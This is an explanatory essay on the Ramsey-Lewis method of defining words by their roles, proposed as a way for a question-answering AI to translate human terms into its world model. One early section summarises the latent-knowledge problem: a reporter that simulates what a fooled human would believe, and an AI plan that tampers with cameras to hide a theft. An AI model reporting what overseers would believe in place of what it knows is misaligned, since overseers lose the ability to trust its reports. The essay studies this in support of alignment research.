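# Defining human terms by their roles: the Ramsey-Lewis method and answers drawn from a machine's world model

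## Human questions and a machine's richer model of the world

Someone asks a machine that can only answer questions how hot a cup of tea is. Its description of the cup consists of the positions and motions of molecules, with no entry for "hot". From that description it can predict what a thermometer in the tea would read and whether the drinker will flinch at the first sip, so the description contains the information in some form. We still need to specify which part of the description "hot" refers to in order to know what a true answer would be.

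The Ramsey-Lewis method, named after the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis, defines a word by the role that common beliefs give to the thing it names. For the word "hot", for example, these include the beliefs that hot things can burn you and that hot drinks cool if you leave them standing. The word then names whatever in fact plays that role. Another philosopher, Frank Jackson, extended the method to a wide range of everyday words. Lewis and Jackson were writing about human theories and vocabularies, but the method also applies to a machine whose vocabulary differs from its users'.

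A world model is the description of the world that an AI system holds and uses to make predictions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) defines world models as describing how the world evolves and how actions influence what happens next. The description can take any form inside the system, such as equations, a table of probabilities, or millions of numbers in a neural network that no one can read directly. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or machine uses to describe the world. The tea drinker's ontology includes cups, liquids and warmth, while the machine's includes molecules. Both describe the same tea, but the machine's description is much more detailed, which makes its predictions better and its contents hard to report to the drinker.

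### Reporting the model or simulating the person

The obvious plan, training the machine on questions that people can answer, may not produce correct answers to questions they can't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021). Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its central component, a predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a search procedure picks the actions that lead to them.

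Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look fine. But the predictor could only get that video right by modelling what would happen in the room, so its calculations must somewhere represent that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. To get at it, they attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that shares its internal computation, and train the reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People have to supply the training answers, so the training cases are easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is plain to see.

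Two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can use the net to calculate the probabilities of others. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

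- The **direct translator** goes through the points, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options that location falls under, and reports the result.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It then runs the human's own net on them, and so works out what a person would believe after watching.

Let $z$ be the full state of the predictor's net and $v$ the part that a person gets to see, the actions and the video. The translator computes $T(z)$ and the simulator computes $H(v)$. On every training case $T(z) = H(v)$, because the weak AI's actions hide nothing and a careful person's beliefs about what happened are correct. The two reporters therefore get the same score. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistake. The reporters' answers differ once a stronger AI runs the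 vault and finds a plan that fools the viewer. Then $T(z)$ is "gone" and $H(v)$ is "inside the SmartVault". A search that relies on the simulator's answers will rate a well-hidden theft as highly as a safe diamond.

More training data doesn't obviously help. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned the tampering supply the answers, and then having AI assistants teach people more science before they answer. Each time, a bad reporter that simulates the better-informed person fits the data. They also consider penalising complicated reporters. This ought to favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the simulator, which has to encode a person's whole way of reasoning. But the simulator stays the same size however large the predictor grows, while the dictionary gets longer with each layer between the two ontologies. A question as simple as how many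 people are in the room might have to be translated through rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields.

None of this proves that training will go wrong. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for worst cases, and reject a strategy as soon as they can tell one plausible story in which it fails. They also doubt that a real mismatch will look much like the one between molecules and teacups. They worry more about messy mismatches, where what happens inside the machine isn't a higher-level or lower-level version of anything a person would recognise.

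When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report, its announcement described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This involves first saying what makes a mapping correct, and then getting training to produce the translator. A theory of what words mean does little to help with the second task. The first is almost obvious for the diamond, since a point in space is either inside the vault or outside it, and Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with such clear answers. Even so, they want a description of how people would recognise the right mapping for any net they might be given, rather than just the hope that people would recognise it when shown it. The Ramsey-Lewis method is a candidate for that description.

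### What a current design assumes about wording

Scientist AI is the best-developed proposal for a machine that only answers questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability of that answer. This probability is an average over all the theories, weighted toward those that are simple and fit the data. If the design works, the machine has no goals of its own, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still cause harm, because people act on its answers.

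Scientist AI's design includes a defence against the human simulator. Ordinary language models learn from text, so they learn what people would write. Scientist AI is supposed to treat "someone wrote X" as the observation and "X is true" as one of its possible hidden causes, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. A user can then ask whether X is true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into formal requirements and explicitly addresses how questions are worded. The system accepts only valid statements, meaning those that assert a property of the world and are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not, though adding context can make them valid, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others." Similarly, "The tea is above 60 °C" is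 valid as it stands, but "The tea is too hot" presumably has to mention a drinker.

A valid statement has a truth value, but the machine may still read it differently from the person who typed it. To address this, the 2026 paper relies on a condition called semantic coverage. A system has semantic coverage if it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a query unless the data logically require it to, so any doubt about meaning shows up as uncertainty in the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that a system with enough data and computation will have semantic coverage for the statements that matter. They argue that a statement about the world has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with what it entails and contradicts, and with measurements, and that a wrong reading would be hard to keep consistent with all of these. They write that the intended meaning is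 "fixed by its role in the surrounding network of constraints".

This is close to the Ramsey-Lewis idea. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect training to give each statement the right role, and they list ways to test whether it has, such as checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They label this expectation an assumption, but they don't say what a statement would be about if several things in the world fitted its role, or if nothing fitted it exactly.

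Even if a machine's theories consist of sentences, and so share our ontology, it may still have the tea problem, because a neural network estimates the probabilities and need not use sentences internally. The 2025 paper concedes that the quick answer to a particular question will generally remain uninterpretable, much as a physicist can't put into words how they judge the movement of water. The 2026 paper concedes that some of the system's beliefs might not be expressible as statements, and that the problem of latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". *AI and World Models* (2026) also notes that Bengio's proposal doesn't define the scope of the world model. The model may therefore include people's social and mental lives, where matching words to things would probably be harder than with tea.

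Scientist AI is still a plan. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build it, intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

### The gap from the richer side

People can't give examples of ideas that are beyond people, so it is hard to picture what a much richer ontology would contain. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by putting humans on the richer side. He imagines humans who serve ants "by the ants' own concepts", doing what the ants would want in terms the ants possess, which may differ from what a human would judge good for ants. The chapter consists largely of short invented memoirs by such humans.

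The fourth memoir is the question-answering case, and Conitzer cites Scientist AI as the detailed version of it. The humans may study whatever they like, but they may only inform the ants, not intervene. They become quite good at telling the ants where food and predators are, although some ants still die because knowing where a predator is doesn't always help an ant escape it. Then a fungus arrives that the humans understand but the ants can't, so the humans' explanations fail and the ants are helpless.

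The food and predator reports show that a large gap in ontology needn't prevent true answers. Humans know far more about anteaters than ants can, but part of the human description corresponds to what ants mean by a predator. How much harder it is to answer truthfully about the fungus depends on what the ants can ask. If they have a notion as thin as "whatever is killing us", the fungus fits it, and the humans could truthfully reply that it is in the east chamber without mentioning spores. Conitzer doesn't discuss this possibility, but his fifth memoir comes close. In it, humans who may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise, lead infected ants away from the colony. This helps, but not enough to stop the fungus spreading.

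Even a perfect translator is limited by the questions the asker can frame. Conitzer is more pessimistic and concludes that a machine that only answers questions might be far less useful than it could have been. That seems right for a machine as far above humans as humans are above ants, but he allows that many researchers have more modest systems in mind. It also matters that people, unlike ants, can learn new words and ask follow-up questions.

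### Role and occupant

The ants' phrase "whatever is killing us" describes a thing only by its relations to other things. A role is the set of relations that common beliefs say a thing has to others, and its occupant is whatever actually has those relations.

A visitor to a village football match may know only that the goalkeeper is the player who stays near the goal, may handle the ball there, and wears a different colour from the rest of the team. The visitor looks at the pitch and finds that one player, Amina, fits this role. If someone asks whether the goalkeeper is left-handed, the visitor has to look at Amina, because the role doesn't specify handedness. If Amina twists an ankle and a defender takes over, the role stays the same but a different player fills it.

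Leaven is a closer match to the machine's situation. For thousands of years bakers knew it as the stuff that makes dough rise, that you carry over from one batch to the next, and that stops working if you scald it, but they didn't know what it was. Biologists eventually found that living microbes, yeasts above all, do those things. The bakers' word had referred to microbes all along because microbes filled that role, although no baker had the concept of a microbe. If a baker asks whether the leaven in a jar is still good, a biologist can examine the cells and answer truthfully in the baker's own terms. That answer may well differ from what the baker would conclude by looking at the jar, and a simulation of the baker would give only the baker's conclusion.

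For a machine that answers questions, the proposal runs as follows:

1. Define the word in the question by its role, using the beliefs about the thing that nearly everyone shares.
2. Find the occupant of that role in the machine's world model, whatever form it takes there.
3. Answer the question about the occupant, drawing on everything the world model contains about it (for the tea, this will be some quantity that depends on how the molecules move).

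## Lewis's method for defining terms by their roles

The goalkeeper and the leaven were easy cases because each was a single unfamiliar word described in familiar ones. Often several unfamiliar words are introduced together, and the explanation of each one uses the others. In two papers, published in 1970 and 1972, Lewis worked out how to define such words all at once. He built on an idea that Ramsey sketched in 1929 and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later developed.

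### Ramsey and Carnap

Ramsey, in *Theories* (1929), treated a theory as a language for discussing the facts it explains. In his deliberately tiny example, a person only ever experiences seeing blue, red or nothing, feeling their eyes open or shut, and taking steps forward or backward. A theory to explain these experiences adds three places arranged in a ring. Place 1 is always blue, place 2 alternates between blue and red, and place 3 is blue or red according to no known law. A "dictionary" connects the theory with the experiences. For example, its entry for "I see blue now" is "I am now at some place, that place is now blue, and my eyes are open."

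The theory and the dictionary together imply predictions that mention only experiences, for instance that nobody feels their eyes open twice without feeling them shut in between. Ramsey asked whether one could also define "place 3 is blue" in terms of experiences. This is always possible if the number of facts is finite, but the definitions are long and partly arbitrary. A definition for place 3 has to give it a colour when nobody is looking, perhaps by counting it as red unless someone sees blue. If the theorist later finds that place 3 follows a cycle of its own, the discovery is false under the old definition, so the theorist has to change what the words mean in order to report it.

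Ramsey concluded that a theory doesn't need such definitions. The theorist can replace the new terms with variables and write "there are α, β and γ such that", followed by the dictionary and the axioms. Here α gives the person's place at each moment, β gives the colour of each place, and γ indicates whether the person's eyes are open. Ramsey compared this with a story that begins "Once upon a time". We can reason about the characters without knowing who they are, as long as we don't mix up two stories.

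Philosophers now call the result a Ramsey sentence. For the bakers' beliefs about leaven, it is "There is something that makes dough rise, that you can carry over from one batch to the next, and that stops working if you scald it." This sentence doesn't use the word "leaven", but it still implies everything that the original beliefs implied about dough, batches and scalding.

Carnap wanted to separate the part of a theory that makes claims about the world from the part that gives its words their meaning. He couldn't do this one belief at a time, because a belief like "Leaven makes dough rise" is informative about dough and also helps to explain "leaven". Instead, he split the theory as a whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013). The factual part is the Ramsey sentence. The meaning-giving part, the Carnap sentence, is a conditional: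 "If there is something that makes dough rise, that you can carry over, and that stops working if you scald it, then leaven is such a thing."

No baking experiment could refute the Carnap sentence. If nothing did all those things, the "if" part of this conditional would be false, so the conditional would still be true. Together, the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are logically equivalent to the original beliefs.

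In 1961 Carnap turned the conditional into an explicit definition. He used the mathematician David Hilbert's epsilon operator, which stands for "some thing or other such that". Leaven is then some thing or other that plays the role. If two things in the jar played it, the definition wouldn't settle which one the word named. Carnap accepted this because he thought that a theory only partially interprets its terms and that later additions can narrow the interpretation.

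### The detective story

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) starts with a detective explaining the death of Mr Body to guests in the drawing room of a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body and gives a long account of what they did. Nobody has used these names before, so the guests can learn what they mean only from the story.

Lewis calls "X", "Y" and "Z" T-terms, because a theory (here the detective's story) introduces them. All the other words in the story are O-terms. Carnap wanted the old vocabulary to be a language for reporting observations, but Lewis deliberately drops this requirement, so the "O" doesn't stand for "observation". An O-term can be mathematical, or a word like "because", provided the guests understood it before the detective began. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) adds that someone can understand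 a word without being able to analyse it. X, Y and Z are ordinary people, not a special theoretical kind of person, and the guests so far know about them only through the story.

Lewis names six people who could fit the three roles: Plum, Peacock, Mustard, Green, White and Scarlet. If nobody plays two parts, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to assign them. Each assignment is an ordered triple, a list of three people whose order matters. In (Plum, Peacock, Mustard), Plum fired the shots into the study, while in (Peacock, Plum, Mustard), Peacock did. Lewis doesn't say how the six spent their time, so we assume the facts in the middle column below. We also cut the story down to four clues.

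| Clue in the story | The facts, we suppose | Triples left |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen years ago, in the gold fields of Uganda, X was Body's partner | Plum and Green were both partners of Body's there | 40 |
| Last week Y and Z conferred in a bar in Reading | Peacock conferred there with Mustard, and Scarlet with White | 8 |
| On Tuesday at 11:17 Y went to the attic | Peacock and Scarlet both went up | 4 |
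| Seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room | Plum, Mustard and Scarlet were there | 1 |

The clue about Uganda leaves two candidates for X and any two of the other five people for Y and Z, which makes 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 triples. The clue about the bar in Reading leaves four ordered pairs for Y and Z, so 2 × 4 = 8 triples remain. The attic clue reduces the pairs to (Peacock, Mustard) and (Scarlet, White), and the billiard room clue then excludes Green and White, leaving only (Plum, Peacock, Mustard). No clue identifies anyone by itself, and omitting any of the four would leave at least one more triple possible. Without the Uganda clue, for example, Scarlet could be X.

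Lewis insists that once the guests learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other triple, they have to conclude that X is Plum. The detective gave "X" its meaning solely by reserving it for whoever played a certain part, so a guest who accepted all the facts in the table and still wondered whether X was Plum would have misunderstood how the detective was using the letter.

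### From the story to a definition

The general method replaces the detective's story with any theory that introduces new terms. Write $\mathbf{t}$ for the list of T-terms $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and $\mathbf{x}$ for a list of variables of the same length. Lewis assumes that the theory is one long sentence, which we can get by joining all its claims with "and". He also assumes that every T-term is a name. This excludes very little, since we can turn "the tea is hot" into "the tea has hotness", where "hotness" names a property and "has" is an O-term. He calls the theory's sentence its postulate:

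$$T[\mathbf{t}]$$

In the detective's case this is "X, Y and Z did such-and-such." If we replace the names with variables we get the realization formula, $T[\mathbf{x}]$, which is the same story with blanks where the names were. A list of things that makes the story true when we put them in the blanks is a realization. The Ramsey sentence is then

$$\exists \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}]$$

or "There are three people who did such-and-such." The Carnap sentence is

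$$\exists \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}] \rightarrow T[\mathbf{t}]$$

or "If any three people did such-and-such, then X, Y and Z did."

Lewis thinks that a detective who uses "X", "Y" and "Z" as if each had a definite bearer implies more than the Ramsey sentence, namely that exactly one triple fits. He therefore replaces the Ramsey sentence with a modified one:

$$\exists \mathbf{y}\, \forall \mathbf{x}\, (T[\mathbf{x}] \leftrightarrow \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{y})$$

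In words, the story is true of exactly one triple. Lewis abbreviates this as $\exists_1 \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}]$. He presents the extra implication of uniqueness as an empirical claim about language. One could test it by asking whether an audience that learned of a second fitting triple would call the story false.

The uniqueness condition applies to the list as a whole, and Lewis warns against splitting it into a separate condition for each name. Suppose the story is just "X loves Y", Plum loves only Peacock, Green loves both White and Scarlet, and nobody else loves anyone. Then exactly one person, Plum, loves exactly one person, but the story has three realizations: (Plum, Peacock), (Green, White) and (Green, Scarlet).

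The Carnap sentence needs a matching change, and Lewis splits it in two:

$$\exists_1 \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}] \rightarrow T[\mathbf{t}]$$
$$\neg \exists_1 \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}] \rightarrow \mathbf{t} = *$$

The upper line means "If exactly one triple did such-and-such, then X, Y and Z did." The asterisk in the lower line is a name that can't name anything, so that line means "If no triple did such-and-such, or more than one did, then 'X', 'Y' and 'Z' name nobody." Together the two lines are equivalent to a single definition:

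$$\mathbf{t} = \iota \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}]$$

The symbol $\iota$ stands for "the", so the definition reads "X, Y and Z are the three people, in that order, who did such-and-such." Carnap's definition uses "some" instead of "the".

A definition should hold whether or not the theory is true, but if the detective has got everything wrong, both sides of the equation name nothing. Lewis uses a logic by Dana Scott that allows empty names and counts an identity between two of them as true. This makes "Santa Claus is the moon of Venus" true. Balcarras, in *Defining Theoretical Terms* (2026), finds this implausible and argues that a weaker logic, or classical second-order logic, would suit Lewis's account better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Bealer argued in 1978 that Lewis's formulas aren't proper definitions at all. Balcarras accepts this but defends the approach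 with some qualifications. When exactly one triple fits, these disputes make no difference to who X is.

### Defining terms together without a circle

The detective's clues seem to explain each name through the others. Z is the person X met in the billiard room, and X is the person who met Z there. As two separate definitions, these would be circular. Philosophers who tried to define mental states in terms of behaviour had the same problem. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, give the example of the belief that it is raining. People who believe this tend to take an umbrella, but only if they also want to stay dry. A definition of the belief therefore has to mention the desire, and a definition of the desire would presumably have to mention beliefs about the weather.

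Lewis avoids the circle by putting the whole pattern into each definition, with variables in place of the names. For X, the definition is

$$t_1 = \iota y_1\, \exists y_2\, \exists y_3\, \forall \mathbf{x}\, (T[\mathbf{x}] \leftrightarrow \mathbf{x} = (y_1, y_2, y_3))$$

In words, X is the person who comes first in the only triple of which the story is true. The right-hand side contains none of "X", "Y" or "Z". The definitions of Y and Z are the same except that they pick out the middle and last members of the triple. Since every definition uses only O-terms, we can work out who X is without first knowing who Y is.

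Simultaneous equations work in a similar way. Neither $x + y = 10$ nor $x - y = 4$ gives the value of $x$, but together they give $x = 7$ and $y = 3$. Butterfield and Gomes pass on a warning that this comparison can mislead, because a set of axioms doesn't in general define each of its terms. Equations don't always determine their unknowns either. For example, $x + y = 10$ and $2x + 2y = 20$ have infinitely many solutions. Whether a set of beliefs defines its terms depends on how much the beliefs rule out and on what the world contains.

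The definitions share one condition, so all three names refer if exactly one triple fits, and otherwise none does. Lewis makes an exception for a story with a small mistake, where the names can still refer to the triple that comes closest to fitting. A statement such as "X has a moustache" also implies the entire story, because it can't be true unless "X" refers to someone. Lewis concludes that, in the same way, a scientific report that an object has some theoretical property implies the laws that define the property. A baker who reports that the leaven in a jar is still good is likewise committed to there being something that makes dough rise, carries over between batches and stops working if you scald it.

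### Deriving the links between two vocabularies

So far we have a definition of "X", but the guests also needed to find out about the suspects. Butterfield and Gomes stress that the method involves three vocabularies: the words to be defined, the old words used to define them, and words from some other body of knowledge that describe the same things. In the detective story, these are "X", "Y" and "Z"; expressions such as "attic" and "bar in Reading"; and the names of the suspects.

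A bridge law is a statement that links the vocabularies of two theories, such as "Light is electromagnetic radiation." On the usual view, a bridge law is a separate hypothesis. Scientists adopt it because it lets them derive one theory from another, which leaves them with fewer independent assumptions. Lewis argues that bridge laws can follow from what scientists already accept, in which case there is no decision to make. His standard example is pain:

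1. Pain is the occupant of a certain role, by the meaning of "pain".
2. The firing of C-fibres is the occupant of that role, by neurophysiology.
3. Therefore pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Butterfield and Gomes acknowledge that philosophers use "C-fibres" as a stand-in for what might be a long technical description. The conclusion follows because two things that are each identical with a third are identical with each other.

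Lewis distinguishes two kinds of information that could support such a conclusion. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a list of names that we understand independently of the theory, here "Plum", "Peacock" and "Mustard". The weak reduction premise is

$$T[\mathbf{r}]$$

or "The story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard." Taken alone, this leaves open whether the story is also true of somebody else. But a guest who also accepts the detective's theory accepts that exactly one triple fits. Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit, so they must be that triple, and $\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{r}$.

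The strong reduction premise is

$$\forall \mathbf{x}\, (T[\mathbf{x}] \leftrightarrow \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r})$$

or "The story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other triple." This implies $\mathbf{r} = \iota \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}]$, and the definition gives $\mathbf{t} = \iota \mathbf{x}\, T[\mathbf{x}]$, so again $\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{r}$. The difference is that nobody has to take the detective's word for anything. A butler who had kept a complete record of everyone's movements could be told only what "X" means, without being told that the story is true, and could work out from the record that X is Plum and that the detective is right.

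Lewis uses the example of a machine to show how we might come to know that nothing else fits. At first we know the machine only by its transition rules, which tell us how its states respond to inputs. Take a ticket gate with two states, A and B:

- In state A, a coin puts the gate into state B, and a push does nothing.
- In state B, a push lets one person through and puts the gate back into state A, and a coin drops into the return tray.

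"A" and "B" are T-terms here, and "coin", "push" and "puts" are O-terms. Later we open the casing and find a latch. A coin lifts the latch, a push turns the arm only if the latch is up, and the turning arm drops the latch. The latch's two positions therefore obey the rules, which is the weak premise. Lewis thinks we can reasonably expect a complete account of the mechanism to show that no other states obey them, and this gives the strong premise. We can then deduce that A is the state in which the latch is down, and B the state in which it is up.

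Suppose the gate also has a small lamp that lights whenever the latch is up. Someone watching from outside might mistake the lit lamp for state B, but the lamp doesn't let anybody through, since the gate would work just as well with the bulb removed. The word "puts" makes the rules causal, so it excludes the lit lamp, which would qualify if the rules described only which things happen together.

Lewis's other example is a theory that posits hormones, which it describes only by the cells that secrete them and the reactions they regulate. Biochemists may later find that substances with certain chemical formulas fill these roles. To show that no other substances do, they need further facts, for instance that a particular gland secretes nothing else. Lewis thinks we often know such facts. When we don't, we have to add a bridge law as a hypothesis, much as on the usual view. He says he doesn't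 know whether most real reductions work without such an added hypothesis. He also concentrates on cases where the old theory survives intact, although he acknowledges that scientists more often correct a theory while explaining it.

Mathematicians and physicists have proved that some roles in physics have only one occupant. Butterfield and Gomes cite a result in special relativity that, given only which events could affect which others, exactly one relation satisfies conditions that most people would accept as part of what "simultaneous" means. Gomes and Butterfield (2020), in *Geometrodynamics as Functionalism about Time*, describe further cases from the theory of gravity. In one, Hojman and colleagues showed in 1976 that the Hamiltonian of general relativity, the quantity that governs how the geometry of space changes over time, is the only one consistent with the way slices of space have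 to fit together within spacetime. These theorems rest on exact premises. Everyday beliefs about tea or leaven are much less exact, so for ordinary words the claim that only one thing fits will usually depend on evidence instead of proof.

### What the definitions take for granted

The method assumes that the O-terms keep fixed meanings. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, points out that Lewis's definitions of mental states eliminate mental words but keep the words for inputs and outputs. The same holds for the method generally, because the defined terms get their meaning from the O-terms. Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell that a purely structural claim, which says only that some relations form a certain pattern, is true of almost any collection with enough members. Lewis's claims are harder to satisfy because they use O-terms we already understand, such as "causes", and an arbitrary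 relation doesn't count as causing.

Lewis makes a similar reply to the philosopher John Winnie, who had proved that scientific theories always have more than one realization. Winnie's proof lets an O-term such as "is bigger than" change its meaning when we apply it to unobservable things, as long as it keeps its meaning for observable ones. Lewis sees no reason to allow this. "Bigger than" means the same for molecules as for teacups, and if we hold that meaning fixed, most of Winnie's extra realizations no longer count.

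This leaves open how the O-terms got their own meanings, since they can't all have got them by this method. Butterfield and Gomes agree with Lewis that if the only constraint on what our words mean were that they should make our beliefs true, it would be far too easy for our beliefs to be true. Something else has to tie at least some words to the world. Lewis later appealed to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, but Butterfield and Gomes reject his version of this idea and leave their own answer open.

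Lewis also assumes that the T-terms refer if the theory is true. This holds for "Leaven makes dough rise", which would be false if leaven didn't exist. It fails for "There is no such person as Santa Claus", which is true because the name refers to nothing, so a claim of that kind can't help to introduce a term. The truth of the theory also mustn't depend on which name we use for a thing. In the detective's story, "Mrs White believes that Y set the bomb" would violate this requirement, because White might believe that Y set the bomb without believing that Peacock did, if she doesn't know they are the same person.

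Finally, the theory must have exactly one realization in the actual world. Lewis allows that it could have been realized in other ways, and claims only that scientists can reasonably hope it is in fact realized in just one. If Green had been in the billiard room instead of Plum, the triple (Green, Peacock, Mustard) would have fitted the story, and "X" would have named Green. Similarly, if a different organism had made our bread rise, "leaven" would have named that organism. These possibilities don't prevent us from finding out what the words actually name.

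A more detailed theory is less likely to have several realizations, because a rival has to satisfy more claims, but it is more likely to have none. With the four clues above, dropping one lets in a rival to Plum, Peacock and Mustard, while adding a false one, such as that Y wore a green hat when Peacock's was blue, would leave no three people who fit. Anyone defining a word by its role has to decide which beliefs to include, and the choice can affect whether the definition picks out anything.

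A theory can also change over time, which was Ramsey's reason for doing without definitions. Lewis considers two ways of handling this. We could define the theory's terms by whichever version is current, but then every correction slightly changes their meaning without anyone noticing. Or we could keep the original version and let the terms name whatever comes closest to fitting it, but then a historian of physics may know more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does. Lewis thinks both options are defensible despite their drawbacks. He hopes the truth lies in between, but he doesn't know what an intermediate position would look like.

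Papineau (1996) accepts that nothing in scientific or everyday thinking separates the beliefs that define a term from those that merely describe the thing it names, so the definitions are imprecise. But he argues that this imprecision doesn't normally affect which thing the term refers to. The detective's full story has many more than four clues, and if it had forty, most selections of thirty would probably still leave only Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

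## Collecting the platitudes behind an ordinary word

The detective's story introduced "X", "Y" and "Z", so the guests knew which claims gave the names their meaning. People used words like "pain", "red" and "lightning" long before any philosopher asked for a definition, and no such story introduced them. To define these words by their roles, we need a substitute for the detective's story.

### A theory that nobody proposed

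Lewis's 1972 paper treats our everyday understanding of the mind as if it were a scientific theory, with the mental words as its T-terms. To state the theory, we collect every platitude we can think of about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. A platitude is a belief that nearly everyone holds and knows others to hold. Lewis suggests that many of these have the form "when someone is in a certain combination of mental states and receives a certain stimulus, that person tends to go into certain other states and make certain movements". Others are just about kinds of mental state, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". We then replace the mental words with variables and define those words all together, as with X, Y and Z. This defines pain, roughly, as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to make people wince and want it to stop.

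Lewis imagines ancestors who talked only about external things, stimuli and behaviour, until a genius among them invented mental states to explain why people behave as they do. The story comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and Lewis calls it a myth. He thinks it may be a good myth, meaning that our mental words mean exactly what they would mean if it were true. He adopts this as a working hypothesis and admits that he hasn't tested it. The only evidence he gives is that the platitudes about mental states sound true by definition and that many philosophers have been tempted to define mental words through behaviour. We would expect both if the platitudes gave the words their meaning.

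Lewis includes a platitude only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The fact that headaches make it hard to concentrate probably qualifies, but how aspirin works doesn't, even though every pharmacist knows it. Lewis's reason is that the meanings of our words are common knowledge, so whatever gives them their meanings must be too. *Naming the Colours* (Lewis 1997) compares this with driving on the left. Each driver keeps left because the others expect it, and they expect it because they know that everyone else does. Speakers depend on one another in the same way when they use a word.

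### Allowing for false platitudes

Some of the things that everyone believes are false. If we joined all the platitudes with "and", a single mistake would leave the word with nothing to name. Lewis therefore forms a cluster of them, which he defines as a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them. A conjunction joins claims with "and", and a disjunction joins them with "or". For example, suppose that everyone believes five things about lightning:

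1. It is a bright flash in the sky.
2. A loud noise follows it.
3. It can set trees on fire.
4. It comes from storm clouds.
5. It never strikes the same place twice.

An electrical discharge between cloud and ground fits the first four. It doesn't fit the last, since lightning hits some tall buildings many times a year. If "most" means at least three, the number of acceptable combinations is

$$\binom{5}{3} + \binom{5}{4} + \binom{5}{5} = 10 + 5 + 1 = 16$$

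The cluster consists of these sixteen conjunctions joined by "or", so a thing fits if it makes at least one of them true. The discharge makes five of them true: the four sets of three that leave out the last platitude, and the set of the first four. (The ten conjunctions of three would have been enough, because anything that fits four or five platitudes also fits three.)

This definition allows any two of the five platitudes to be false, and nobody has to decide in advance which two. No single platitude is true by definition, so people could discover that lightning sometimes comes out of a clear sky. The definition guarantees only that if lightning exists, at least three of the five are true of it. Lewis similarly concludes that either pain and other mental states don't exist or most of our platitudes about them are true.

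If three of the five platitudes were mistaken, nothing would count as lightning. The cluster also gives every platitude the same weight. Fireworks fit three of them, since they are bright flashes in the sky, a loud noise follows them, and they can set trees on fire. They don't come from storm clouds, and they burst over the same field every New Year, but three is enough. Both the discharge and the fireworks then satisfy the cluster. Lewis held at this time that if two things fill a word's role, the word names neither, so "lightning" would strictly name nothing.

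Lewis's exception for near-realizations, which fit a theory apart from a small mistake, works better here. Applied to the full list, it selects the discharge, which fits four platitudes, over the fireworks, which fit three. Another remedy is to make some platitudes compulsory. Lewis considers doing this with the claim that nobody believes they are in pain without being in pain, but he neither endorses nor rejects the idea. If lightning has to come from storm clouds and fit at least two of the other four platitudes, 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 combinations remain, and fireworks satisfy none of them.

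The result also depends on how we divide up the beliefs. If we split "it can set trees on fire" into one platitude about oaks and another about pines, fireworks gain a point even though people's beliefs haven't changed. Real lists would also be longer. With thirty platitudes and "most" meaning more than half, there are about 459 million acceptable combinations. We can count how many platitudes a thing fits instead of listing the combinations, but we would need some view about which platitudes matter.

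### Drawing out what people know without saying it

Most people would struggle to list even five platitudes about pain. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis compares our understanding of the mind, which philosophers call folk psychology, with our knowledge of grammar. We can tell whether an explanation of someone's behaviour makes sense, just as we can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but we can't state the principles we use. In a note, he corrects his 1972 account and writes that eliciting these principles "is no mere matter of gathering platitudes".

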